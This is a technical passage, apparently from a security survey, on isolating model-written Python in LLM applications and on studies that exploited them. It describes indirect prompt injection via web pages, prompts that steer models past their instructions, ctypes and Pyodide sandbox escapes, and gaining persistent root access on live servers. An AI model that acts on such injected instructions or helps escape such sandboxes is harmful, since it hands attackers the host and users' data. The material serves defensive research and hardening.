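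Smolagents and asteval both restricted the syntax a program could use. The escapes worked because the values and functions it could reach through that syntax were real Python objects, with abilities the interpreters did not restrict.

### Monty: an interpreter with its own objects

Monty avoids those objects. The company Pydantic wrote it in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. According to Docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21*, Monty parses Python and runs it on its own virtual machine, without any part of the standard Python interpreter. A list in Monty is Monty's own data structure, so it has no links to the application's classes and modules.

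A program in Monty starts with no access to files, environment variables or the network. The developer can supply host functions, which run in the application and return only a value. In an example from Pydantic's *Monty*, the model works out how long a bar of chocolate could power a 10-watt bulb. Its program calls a host function, `nutrition`, gets back 230 kilocalories and calculates 26.7 hours. The program has no access to the function's code or to the database that a real version would query.

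Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server running Monty, and counted almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs won in less than 48 hours by exploiting a mistake in Monty's garbage collector, the component that frees memory no longer in use. The collector could free a list while Monty was still sorting it, and the attacker could then put other data in the same memory. Rust normally prevents this kind of error, but Pydantic had turned off some of Rust's checks in a small part of the code. Monty 0.0.16 fixes the flaw.

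Unlike the escapes in smolagents and asteval, this failure came from a programming error, and fixing it took nothing away from legitimate programs. Nobody escaped in the second round of the contest, which began at the end of May 2026, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. That is encouraging, but Monty is young, and version 0.0.21 was still labelled experimental. The company Prefect, which uses Monty and helped to fund the second reward, pointed out in Pydantic's announcement that an escape compromises the host if Monty runs inside an application. Pydantic has since moved Monty into a separate process.

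### How much of Python is left

Monty's protection limits the range of programs it can run. Pandas depends on compiled code written for the standard Python interpreter, so Monty can't run the bar-chart script or even the expression that found Tokyo. A developer can supply host functions for tables, such as one that takes a column name and returns the row with the largest value, but users can then ask only for what those functions provide.

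Smolagents lets developers choose a point between the two extremes by authorising more imports. NCC Group, a security company, advises against this because it can lead to serious vulnerabilities. It recommends limiting generated Python to logic, maths, text handling and tool calls, and having developers write a restricted tool for anything that involves a database or the internet. Even a library that looks harmless can cause problems. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, an image library, which a program could use to fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures.

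There are few measurements of how much useful code these restrictions exclude. STELP rejected 1.9% of safe programs, but its settings were chosen to suit those programs, so the rate in a real application is probably higher. Given STELP's explanations for its rejections, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 90.2% of the unsafe samples in fewer than two retries. Those samples were short exercises with something harmful added, and the original tasks didn't need the forbidden part. Rewriting can't repair a program that needs a feature the language lacks, such as a script that depends on pandas.

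Speed is the other reason to accept a smaller language. Pydantic measured 1.2 milliseconds for Monty to provide a fresh sandbox and run ten commands, compared with 900 milliseconds for a local Docker container. The test conditions favoured Monty because the application had already started a pool of Monty workers, while Docker started from nothing and had to repeat all earlier commands before each new one. Monty's subset of Python may be enough for an agent that mostly calls tools and does arithmetic, but a tool that draws any chart a user asks for still needs ordinary Python.

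## Isolation outside the Python process

An application that needs ordinary Python can run the script outside its own process, in a container, a virtual machine or the user's browser, and take back only the result. An attacker who controls the script can still run code there, but should find little worth stealing and no route to the application's process.

Starting a second Python process is a small step in this direction:

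```python
import subprocess, sys
orders = ["tea", "rice", "salt"]
code = "print('orders' in globals())"
exec(code)                                     # prints True
subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", code])   # prints False
```

The second interpreter has its own memory, so the script can't read the list. But it runs under the same user account, so it can open the same files, and it inherits the application's environment variables. Proper isolation also has to block access to those files and variables.

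### Where the script can run

A container gives a program its own view of the file system and can limit its memory and network access. It still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, devices and network connections. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that code in a container can therefore attack the kernel directly and can use a kernel flaw to take over the whole machine. gVisor reduces this risk by handling a container's requests in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a plain container but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

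In December 2024, NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* described lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker as requiring substantial resources and engineering work. By January 2026, the company's AI Red Team recommended virtualization for agents that run arbitrary code, noting that the added delay is often small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

A remote session runs the script on another company's machines. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, offers isolated sessions, each with its own file system. The last option in the table is Pyodide, a version of Python that can run in a web page.

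| Where the script runs | What it shares with the application's server | Delay | Python libraries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Under a second in Pydantic's test | Almost any | Server time, and Docker or similar to maintain |
| Container with gVisor | Part of the kernel, through gVisor | Some extra on each request to the kernel | Almost any | Similar to a container |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Usually small next to the model's reply | Almost any | More memory and engineering |
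| Remote session | A network connection and file-transfer functions | A network round trip, plus startup | Whatever the provider allows | The provider's fees |
| Pyodide in the browser | Nothing, except what the web page exchanges with the server | The browser must first download Python and its libraries | Many, including some with compiled parts | Little server time |

### How code got out

The weak point in isolation is often a connection deliberately added to share settings or move files. Auto-GPT, for example, ran generated code in a container, but one way of starting Auto-GPT undermined the container's isolation.

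Auto-GPT's project folder contained `docker-compose.yml`, which tells Docker how to set up the container and what it can access. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37273*, this file mounted its own folder in the container without write protection. A generated program could therefore replace the settings with ones that grant more access and take control of the host the next time someone started Auto-GPT. Version 0.4.3 fixes the flaw. The general remedy is to keep a sandbox's configuration where the code inside can't write to it.

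Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes an attack that starts from a web page and reaches the host. A user asked Auto-GPT to summarise a website whose text contained hidden instructions, and GPT-4 responded by writing and running the attacker's Python. The instructions took about a day to refine and then worked more than 90% of the time. This is much better evidence that indirect injection can lead to RCE than anything published about LangChain's dataframe agent. But the attack was tested on a 2023 model, and it required the user to approve commands in advance or turn approval off.

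People who ran Auto-GPT directly on their own machines had better separation, because Auto-GPT ran generated Python in a clean container without access to the user's OpenAI key. In versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, though, the function that saved a script before running it accepted file names that led outside the workspace, so a script could overwrite part of Auto-GPT and run on the host after a restart.

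Semantic Kernel had a similar problem with files in 2026, although it ran the model's code on Azure and not on the user's machine. Its Python plugin included functions that copy files between the remote session and the host, and these functions have to run on the host. In the .NET version, according to Microsoft, a developer had accidentally labeled the download function as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file. Without any flaw in Azure's isolation, an injected prompt could make the model write a script in the session and download it to a folder whose contents Windows runs when the user signs in.

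That is CVE-2026-25592. Microsoft removed the label in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, so only the developer's own code can call the function. It also added a check on the destination for developers who use it. Such a check has to work out where a path really leads before comparing it with the permitted folder:

```python
from pathlib import Path
folder = Path("/srv/downloads")

def permitted(name):
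    return (folder / name).resolve().is_relative_to(folder)

permitted("chart.png")      # True
permitted("../notes.txt")   # False
```

The upload function had the reverse flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a prompt could make it copy private files into the session. Developers have to turn on Microsoft's protection for uploads themselves.

CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, lost its isolation in a different way. Its Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run Python in a Docker container. If Docker wasn't available, the tool switched to an in-process filter, as CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) explains. The logic amounted to this:

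```python
def run(code, docker_available):
    if docker_available:
        return "runs in a container"
    return "runs behind a filter"

run("print('hello')", False)   # gives 'runs behind a filter'
```

Code could escape because the filter's blocklist omitted `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call C functions. CVE-2026-2275 covers the escape, and CVE-2026-2287 covers the failure to check that Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback, but conceded that users might expect isolation throughout. An application could pass a security review with Docker running and lose its protection months later when Docker stopped.

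Replacing the last line of `run` with an error would have been safer, but it would have caused an outage whenever Docker failed. CrewAI at first planned to extend the blocklist and considered a change like this. By May 20, 2026, it had removed the tool and was directing developers to external sandboxes such as E2B and Daytona. The company says current releases fix all the reported flaws.

### Pyodide in the browser and on the server

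Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a binary format that browsers can run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't read anything beyond it. For everything else it depends on functions from the surrounding JavaScript. Pyodide is generous with these. According to Pyodide's *JavaScript API*, its `js` module gives Python the JavaScript global object by default, through which a script can call JavaScript functions:

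```python
import js
js.console.log("hello")
```

These lines write "hello" to the web page's console in a browser, or to the server's console under Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.

That difference explains why Pyodide protects a server only in the first case. Browsers already treat every web page as untrusted, and Pyodide's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that JavaScript in a browser can't load files from the user's disk. A script that escapes from Python into JavaScript there gains only the access any web page has. Node.js normally gives JavaScript access to files, environment variables and other programs, so a script that makes the same escape on a server reaches the host process.

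NVIDIA describes how to run chart code in the user's browser. The model writes a Plotly script, much as it did for Vanna. The server puts the script in a web page as text and never runs it. The browser then loads Pyodide, installs Plotly, runs the script and draws the chart. If a user tricks the model into writing a hostile script, the script runs on that user's own computer.

A script that comes from indirect injection, however, may run in a victim's browser. By default the script can access the page around it, so it could probably read what the page displays and send requests as the logged-in user. A developer can limit this by running Pyodide in a separate frame that has no access to the main page. Pyodide is also awkward for large tables, since the browser must download any data the script needs.

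Pyodide has a poor record on servers. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) tested seven products that ran Python in Pyodide and tried to restrict it from within. All seven left `ctypes` available, which CrewAI had also failed to block. Emscripten, the compiler behind Pyodide, includes C functions that run text as JavaScript, and a script could call them through `ctypes` even when the `js` module was blocked.

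| Product | JavaScript host | Response |
|---|---|---|
| n8n (workflows) | Node.js | Moved Python to external runners |
| Grist (spreadsheets) | Node.js | Moved to Deno with restricted permissions in 1.7.9 |
| Terrarium (sandbox for generated code) | Node.js | Archived without a fix for this flaw |
| smolagents (agents) | Deno | Removed the WebAssembly option |
| langchain-sandbox | Deno | Archived |
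| stlite (desktop apps) | Node.js, in an optional mode | No change; left to whoever deploys it |
| cibuildwheel (package testing) | Node.js | No change; left to whoever deploys it |

Deno, an alternative to Node.js, blocks access to files, programs and the network unless the developer grants permission. This can limit the damage, but smolagents had granted permission to start programs so that agents could use tools. In langchain-sandbox, the escape used a route that Deno's permission for starting programs didn't govern. Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing `ctypes` and the unneeded Emscripten functions, and putting the whole process in a container or behind a similar barrier.

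Cohere, a company that develops language models, built Terrarium specifically to run model-written code. Terrarium gave Python a few stand-in objects instead of the full JavaScript global object. One was an ordinary JavaScript object, with links to the object it inherits from. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes how a script could follow these links to Node.js, much as a script can climb Python's class hierarchy, and run commands as root, the most powerful account, inside Terrarium's container.

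Cohere fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-5752, in version 1.0.1 and then archived the project. In April, CERT/CC relayed advice to upgrade to 1.0.1 or migrate. Upgrading is no longer enough, because 1.0.1 still has the `ctypes` flaw, which is now tracked as CVE-2026-61522 and has a severity score of 9.3. The container is still an outer barrier, but a script that escapes the sandbox can read the container's environment variables and may reach databases on its network.

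Flowise, a visual tool for building LLM applications, combined server-side Pyodide with a blocklist. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-41265* (2026) attributed a flaw in Flowise's Airtable agent to a lack of proper sandboxing for the model's script. Version 3.1.0 fixed the flaw, but a filter bypass later reopened it and a similar one in the CSV agent, according to GitLab. NVD's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), published in August, confirms that a prompt to the CSV agent could produce a script that passed the blocklist and ran with the server's privileges.

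Flowise also never applied the blocklist to the template that loads the table, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264*. Someone with permission to edit a workflow could plant code there, and an anonymous visitor's request would then run it. Version 3.1.3 fixes all three August flaws. Because the April repairs failed so soon, anyone who offers these agents to the public should also isolate the Flowise server itself.

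WebAssembly can work on a server without a JavaScript host. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison notes that Pyodide doesn't support use from server-side Python, so he uses MicroPython, a smaller interpreter. As with Monty, the application decides which of its own functions the script can call. MicroPython can't run pandas, so this approach doesn't suit tools that work with tables.

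### Testing a sandbox with SandboxEval

Sandboxes are easy to misconfigure. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. They wrote 51 small Python tests that a developer can run inside a sandbox to see what generated code could do there. They ran the tests on a live installation of Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems that runs untrusted code in containers with gVisor, resource limits and almost no network access.

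| What the tests try to do | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read system information | 10 | Mostly succeeded, including environment variables; other users and processes stayed hidden |
| List directories | 6 | Succeeded inside the container |
| Read file owners, permissions and other attributes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Change files, folders and permissions | 17 | Could write only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
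| Communicate with outside systems | 8 | Blocked |
| Perform dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down | 7 | Blocked |

The most useful finding was that the environment variables included keys and internet addresses. The researchers had to review whether the container needed them. On a research laptop without a sandbox, by contrast, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

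SandboxEval checks configuration, and passing it doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues often tested for permission to do something instead of doing it. For example, if a script could write random data to many folders, they inferred that it might fill the disk. The tests also don't cover kernel exploits or the kind of file-transfer mistake that Microsoft found. But a developer could run them after every change to a sandbox to catch a newly exposed key or an open network connection.

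### What remains within reach

Even a perfect sandbox exposes whatever the application puts into it. A script that analyses customer records has to read them, so an attacker who controls the script can read them too. The application can reduce the loss by supplying only the columns and rows the current user may see. It also has to keep sessions isolated from each other. Rabin and colleagues mention a study of OpenAI's code sandbox in which files uploaded in one session were accessible from another. NVIDIA advises destroying sandboxes after use or at regular intervals, because old ones accumulate data and passwords from earlier tasks.

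Outgoing network access is the next concern, because stolen data is of little use to a remote attacker unless the script can send it out. A script with an open connection can send a table to another server or let the attacker type commands directly. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports that blocking such connections forced the red team to work through the agent's chat, which made the attacks slower and less reliable.

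The red team could still often get passwords and access keys out through the chat by leading the agent step by step to print them. An application that returns a script's output to the user always has this channel. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping keys out of the sandbox and out of the model's prompt. Environment variables are no safer, because a single line of generated code can read them all. If a task needs a key, the key should expire quickly and permit only that task.

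The sandbox's output can also do harm when the application trusts it. Suppose that a script has counted the free seats and returned the number as text:

```python
int("795")          # gives 795
int("len('tea')")   # raises ValueError
```

`int` accepts a number or fails. If the application used `eval` instead, or loaded the result from a pickle file, the script could run code in the host process. Output also needs care when it goes back to a model, because it may contain instructions, and when a web page displays it as HTML. With Pyodide in the browser, the server can't assume that a returned result is genuine, because users control their own browsers.

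### Current recommendations

The July 2026 post is based on six months of attacks on AI agents. The defense that NVIDIA's team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge requests. The team routinely got around both. It recommends controls that the model can't influence, in roughly this order:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users talk to the agent.
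2. Run generated commands only in a hardened sandbox that can't edit its own configuration.
3. Block outgoing connections except to the addresses the task needs.
4. Keep keys in a separate secrets manager, and issue short-lived ones on demand.
5. Install packages only from approved repositories.
6. Give the agent only the tools it needs, and never let it write to a folder from which something else runs programs.

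Recent models come last on the list, as a help against manipulation and not a substitute for the rest.

A public chatbot can't rely on the first item, so most of its protection must come from the next three. These are easier to apply to a chart tool than to the chat-connected agents that NVIDIA mostly tested. An agent that fixes bugs and submits patches, for example, needs network access and credentials for the company's code, and may have to install packages. A chart script needs only one table and a few libraries, which the developer can install beforehand, so its sandbox needs no keys, package installation or network connection.

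## What a test of 51 applications found

Hardly any of the 51 public applications that Liu and colleagues attacked ran generated code in a sandbox. The researchers exploited 17 of the applications and achieved RCE in 16 of those. The way an application ran code stopped the attack in only two cases. The researchers had first scanned LLM frameworks for flaws, which told them what kinds of application to look for.

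### Working backwards from exec

The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, looks for functions that fit their definition of a vulnerable API. The usual method is to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, but this takes too long for a large framework. LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files, and an existing tool, PyCG, had produced no result for it after 24 hours.

LLMSmith starts at the sink and examines only the files it needs:

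1. It searches the framework for files that contain the name of a sink, such as `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess.run`.
2. It builds a call graph of those files and finds the function that calls the sink.
3. It searches for that function's name and repeats the process.
4. It stops at a function meant for application developers, or when it finds no more callers.

A very small framework might look like this:

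```python
def ask(question):        # for application developers
    return run_tool(question)

def run_tool(text):
    return eval(text)     # sink

ask("2 + 3")              # gives 5
```

LLMSmith would start at `eval`, find `run_tool`, search for that name and arrive at `ask`.

Some calls are harder to trace. In LangChain, the `exec` is in `PythonAstREPLTool`'s `_run` method, but the agent runs whichever tool it has been given, so no line of code calls this particular `_run` by name. LLMSmith instead searches for places that create a `PythonAstREPLTool`, which leads it to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. It handled six of the eight indirect calls like this. The researchers report the two misses as a 25% false-negative rate, which excludes flaws whose sink LLMSmith never searched for.

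LLMSmith found 51 call chains in 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds. PyCG found 13 and exceeded a one-hour limit on four of the frameworks. The average chain length in each framework was between two and six functions, although one chain in Langflow had 12.

A call chain doesn't prove that a framework is vulnerable, because LLMSmith traces calls without checking what data they carry:

```python
def greet(text):
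    exec("print('hello')")   # text never reaches exec
```

The researchers checked each chain by hand and found that 44 could run arbitrary code. The other seven failed because LLMSmith had confused two functions with the same name, because an attacker couldn't control what reached the sink, or because the framework had protection, such as Auto-GPT's container. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 13.7%, which matches all seven failures, and another of 2.0%, which matches a single chain, presumably one that LLMSmith had traced wrongly.

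### Twenty vulnerabilities and 13 CVEs

| Framework | Call chains | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 15 | 5 |
| Langflow | 11 | 2 |
| PandasAI | 5 | 3 |
| MetaGPT | 4 | 2 |
| LlamaIndex | 3 | 2 |
| Griptape | 3 | 1 |
| Lagent | 3 | 1 |
| Pandas-llm | 2 | 2 |
| Langroid | 2 | 1 |
| Auto-GPT | 2 | 0 |
| Vanna | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **51** | **20** |

Nineteen of the 20 vulnerabilities allow RCE, and the other is PandasAI's file-access flaw. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The total includes some shared mistakes more than once. For example, LangChain's CSV, pandas and Spark agents count as three vulnerabilities, although they share one CVE.

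The researchers received credit for 13 CVEs. They also list a 14th, for a flaw that someone else had found first in how LangChain loads prompts from files. Other counts come from earlier stages of the work. Liu and colleagues reported 13 vulnerabilities and seven CVEs in an October 2023 draft that covered six frameworks. In *LLM4Shell*, a set of conference slides, Liu and Li (2024) reported 15 vulnerabilities and 11 CVEs for eight frameworks.

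Two of the frameworks added later, MetaGPT and Lagent, are for building agents. Lagent's Python tool ran code without checking it, and an attacker could exploit the tool without any special wording (CVE-2024-25834). One of MetaGPT's two flaws, CVE-2024-5454, has a severity score of 8.4.

The second LlamaIndex flaw affected version 0.10.25 of `PandasQueryEngine`, the release after the one that fixed two bypasses of `safe_eval`. The researchers got past the filter through a third-party library, much as HiddenLayer later did with pandas. The flaw has no CVE, so a developer relying on CVE records would not have known about it.

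Eight of the framework teams replied within a day or two, but fixes often took much longer. The researchers predicted that such flaws would persist for some time. By May 2026, a dataset described in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) contained 116 vulnerabilities in LLM-related software, including types other than RCE.

### How the researchers chose the applications

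To find open-source applications, the researchers searched GitHub for code that used any of six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, and found 453 projects. An attack needs a running website, so they looked for site addresses in the projects' descriptions and README files, where developers often put them. They found 2,398 addresses, but only four of a random sample of 100 led to an application.

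A filter removed links to images and social networks, links from the frameworks' own projects, and sites outside a list of known hosting services. That left 157 addresses, of which 65 led to applications. The researchers then checked these by hand and discarded any that were broken, required beta access or didn't use a vulnerable function.

The researchers couldn't search the code of closed applications, so they extracted keywords from the GitHub projects, had GPT-3.5 group them, and used the results to search online directories of AI applications. "Data analysis" matched 16 of the applications they eventually tested and "data science" matched 14, with some overlap. The search produced 136 candidates, and 27 remained after the researchers removed those that didn't work or that required payment, beta access or a complicated registration.

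The final sample also had 24 open-source applications. According to the 2023 draft, the researchers first found eight of these while searching for closed applications, then found their code on GitHub.

### Ruling out invented output

A model can invent the output of a command it never ran. When asked for lines 5 to 10 of a file named `test.py`, one application returned text that looked odd to the researchers. Its developer and a review of its code confirmed that the application could not run code. If the researchers had judged by plausible output alone, they might have counted it as vulnerable.

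They therefore gave each application three problems that a model of the time was unlikely to solve without running code. One was a long calculation, another was to decode a string written in a format called base85, and the third was to compute a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of some text:

```python
import hashlib
print(hashlib.sha256(b"tea").hexdigest())   # prints 64 characters
```

A model can easily make up a plausible 64-character hash, but it is very unlikely to guess the correct one. An application passed if it solved at least two of the three problems, and 20 of the 51 did. The calculation would be less useful now that models can do long sums without tools. A correct hash also shows only that code ran, not whether it ran on the application's server or in the user's browser.

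The whole test had six steps:

1. Ask the application to print something or do a simple sum.
2. Give it the three problems.
3. Ask it to run an ordinary system command, such as one that lists files.
4. If that fails, try again with wording that steers the model past its restrictions, or with code that evades a sandbox.
5. Check whether the server can connect to a machine that the researchers control.
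6. Try to download and run a script that gives the researchers lasting control of the server.

The researchers automated much of this with Selenium, a tool that clicks and types in a web browser. According to the 2023 draft, a complete successful attack took 97 seconds on average, most of it spent interacting with the website.

The researchers ran these tests on other people's live servers. According to the paper's ethics statement, they reported every flaw and withheld the applications' names. The statement doesn't mention asking for permission beforehand.

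### What the attacks achieved

| Result | Open-source (24) | Closed (27) | All (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited in any way | 14 (58.3%) | 3 (11.1%) | 17 (33.3%) |
| SQL injection only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RCE | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| RCE with lasting remote control | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Lasting control with root access | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Seven of the 16 applications with RCE ran the researchers' command when asked directly. Another seven ran it only after the researchers overrode the model's instructions or safety training, and two required code that bypassed a sandbox. The PandasAI experiment required both techniques, so most of these applications were easier to exploit than PandasAI.

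All 16 servers could connect to outside machines, which made it much easier to gain lasting control. The researchers gained root access on four applications. Two were already running as root, and on the other two the researchers used a badly configured permission that lets a program run with its owner's privileges. None required a kernel attack.

The results also support the advice to isolate generated code. The researchers achieved RCE in 16 (80%) of the 20 applications that appeared able to run code. For anyone who knows that their application runs model-written code, this figure is more relevant than the overall 33.3%, which includes many applications that couldn't run code or didn't work.

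### Why the other attacks failed

| Reason | Open-source | Closed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application crashed or didn't work properly | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| It couldn't run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Other or unknown, including limits on queries | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| It restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It protected code execution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **24** | **34** |

Both applications in the last row used Pyodide to run the code in the user's browser. Few developers do this, and the researchers suggest that the rest are either unaware of the danger or don't want to give up speed and libraries.

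Thirteen applications, the largest group, failed for reasons unrelated to security. Some of them might have been exploitable had they worked.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between open-source and closed applications to the attacker's ability to read the code, which reveals whether there is a flaw and how to exploit it. But the two groups also differed from the start. The researchers knew that the open-source applications used a vulnerable function, whereas they had only descriptions of the closed ones, nine of which turned out not to run code.

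Among applications that worked and could execute code, the researchers exploited 14 of 16 open-source ones (88%) and three of 12 closed ones (25%). The gap is still large, so access to the code probably helped. However, the attacks failed on five of the 12 closed applications for other or unknown reasons, which makes the comparison uncertain. Keeping the code private was not a reliable defense, since the researchers gained lasting control of all three closed applications they exploited and root access to two.

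### What an attacker could reach

The most immediate loss is the developer's secrets. According to the paper, most of the applications kept their OpenAI keys in the server's environment variables. An attacker with such a key can use the model at the developer's expense. The server may also hold remote login settings, the developer's prompts, and the source code of a closed application. Liu and Li also list keys for cloud services.

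An attacker can also harm the application's other users without contacting them. A successful prompt injection into a chatbot usually affects only the attacker's own conversation. With RCE, the attacker can change the program that serves everybody:

```python
def answer(question):
    return "795 seats are free."

exec("def answer(question): return 'I do not know!'")
answer("How many seats are free?")   # gives 'I do not know!'
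```

The researchers demonstrated a similar attack on their own copy of one of the open-source applications. They edited its main file so that the application answered every question about a table with "I don't know!" An attacker could instead supply false answers or offensive text.

In a second demonstration, they changed an application to record users' OpenAI keys. Many small applications ask users to supply their own key so that the developer doesn't have to pay for their questions. The altered application saved each key and then worked as usual, so users had no reason to suspect anything. The same method could collect users' questions and uploaded files.

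The altered application could also tell users that they need a secret token and offer them malware disguised as a file containing it. The 2023 draft describes a subtler attack on applications that have one feature that writes programs for users to download and another that is vulnerable to RCE. An attacker could use the vulnerable feature to insert harmful code into the downloads.

Application developers responded to reports more slowly than the frameworks' teams did. Some protected their applications within two hours, but those who replied took two or three days on average. Seven of the 17 reports had received no reply when the paper appeared, which may have left those applications' users exposed.

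### Limits of the sample

The researchers looked for applications that were likely to have this flaw, so the study doesn't show that a third of all LLM applications are vulnerable. Most LLM applications probably never run model-written Python, and a random sample would almost certainly have had a lower rate.

The selection also favoured small, free projects. Requiring a known hosting service probably removed many open-source applications with their own web addresses. One of the accepted services was Streamlit's, which developers often use for demonstrations. The researchers excluded closed applications that required payment or complicated registration, which probably ruled out most business software. The paper describes some of the applications as experimental, but the vulnerable ones included commercial products and projects with more than 700 GitHub stars.

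The paper was published in October 2024, but its October 2023 draft already reports the same 51 applications and the same totals for RCE, lasting control and root access. Only the framework scan grew after that. The results therefore don't show how well the attacks would work on models from 2024 or on current models, which are much harder to hijack. The test also predates LangChain's opt-in setting.

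Newer models would probably have stopped some of the seven attacks that depended on steering the model. They might also have refused some of the seven plain requests, because listing a server's files has little to do with analysing a table. But an attack's wording has to suit the model, and the researchers used a largely fixed set of prompts. If those prompts had a low success rate today, that might only mean the old wording no longer works.

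## Later measurements and automatic detection

Since the test of 51 applications, researchers have built tools that look for similar flaws in any application's code. The usual method of finding injection flaws tracks data through the code but can't follow it through the model, so these tools have to handle that step.

### Why taint analysis stops at the model

The usual method is taint analysis. A tool marks outside input as tainted, follows it through the program and reports a flaw if it reaches a sink before anything has made it safe. When tainted input goes into a function, the tool reads the function's code to see whether the input affects the result:

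```python
def repeat(text):
    return text + text   # depends on text

def greet(text):
    return "hello"       # does not
```

If `text` is tainted, the result of `repeat` is tainted and the result of `greet` is not. A call to a language model offers no such code to read:

```python
a = model("Answer yes or no. Is this a drink? " + text)
b = model("Write Python code for this task: " + text)
```

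The two calls look alike to the tool, but the first normally returns one word and the second returns a program shaped by `text`. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established analysis tools, never treat a model's reply as tainted, so they miss every flow that passes through one. Treating every reply as tainted causes false alarms instead. An attacker could use only 110 of the 353 input-sink pairs the researchers examined, so a tool that flagged every pair would be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

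### AgentFuzz: run the agent and watch

A tool doesn't have to predict the model's reply if it can run the application. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, took this approach with AgentFuzz. (The first author is Fengyu Liu, not the Tong Liu who led the work on LLMSmith.) AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that sends an application many inputs and adjusts them according to what happens:

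1. It finds the sinks in the agent's source code and traces the function calls that lead to each one.
2. A language model writes a first prompt based on the functions' names. If `calculator` leads to `eval`, the prompt might ask the agent to use its calculator on a sum.
3. AgentFuzz sends the prompt and records which functions run.
4. It scores each prompt by how close it came to the sink, then rewrites a promising one to make the agent choose a different tool or pass a different argument.
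5. Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test such as `print(1)` and checks whether it arrives there.

The argument matters because a tool may run the dangerous call only under some condition. One agent had a search tool that worked roughly like this:

```python
def search(content):
    if "source_doc" in content:
        return eval(content.split(":")[1])

search("tea")                # eval never runs
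search("source_doc:2 + 3")   # gives 5
```

AgentFuzz works out what the condition requires, finds the part of the prompt that became the argument and changes that part.

Fengyu Liu and colleagues tested local copies of 20 open-source agents, all using GPT-4o. Each agent had a web interface and more than 1,000 GitHub stars. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. The researchers then manually replaced the harmless tests with real attacks, and all 34 worked. Fourteen of the attacks required wording that got past the model's instructions or safety training, and five required code that escaped a sandbox. The paper reports 23 CVEs in its abstract and 27 in a later passage.

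LLMSmith flagged 342 call chains in the same agents, but only 10 were real flaws, a far worse rate than in its scan of frameworks. A framework function usually passes on whatever the developer gives it, but in a finished application the developer has often set in advance what reaches the sink. When Fengyu Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had classified as safe, they found that users had no control over what reached 78 of them and that strict checks protected another four.

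The remaining sink was vulnerable. AgentFuzz missed it because it tests one prompt at a time, whereas the agent stored the attacker's text and ran it only during a later message. The 83 sinks were a random tenth of all the sinks, so AgentFuzz may have missed around ten flaws, although an estimate based on a single case is unreliable. The reported detection rate of 97% is therefore probably too high. It is based on only 35 known flaws, and AgentFuzz itself had found 34 of them.

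These flaws include SQL injection and server-side request forgery (SSRF), which is tricking a server into sending web requests, as well as RCE. LLMSmith searches only for `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`. It missed 16 of the 35 flaws because they used other functions, which implies that the remaining 19 ended in one of those three. Some of the 16 can also run code, such as one in which an agent passed the model's reply to the Jinja2 template library.

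The researchers also noticed that some developers had put their code tool in a container but left a sink elsewhere, for example in the component that reads the model's replies. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a related fuzzer, also tested on 20 open-source agents. It found 36 flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources, which is a separate problem from remote code execution.

### TaintP2X: start from the model's reply

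Running agents from thousands of projects is hard because each one needs setup. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the model's reply as tainted input and traces it to a sink without running anything. "P2X" stands for "prompt-to-anything", because the sink could be a database, a file or a web request as well as `exec`.

TaintP2X recognises 97 standard ways of calling a model and 236 sink functions. Developers often wrap model calls in other functions, so TaintP2X uses a language model to identify these wrappers too. The language model also discards cases where the prompt is fixed text that no user can influence, or where a check makes the reply safe.

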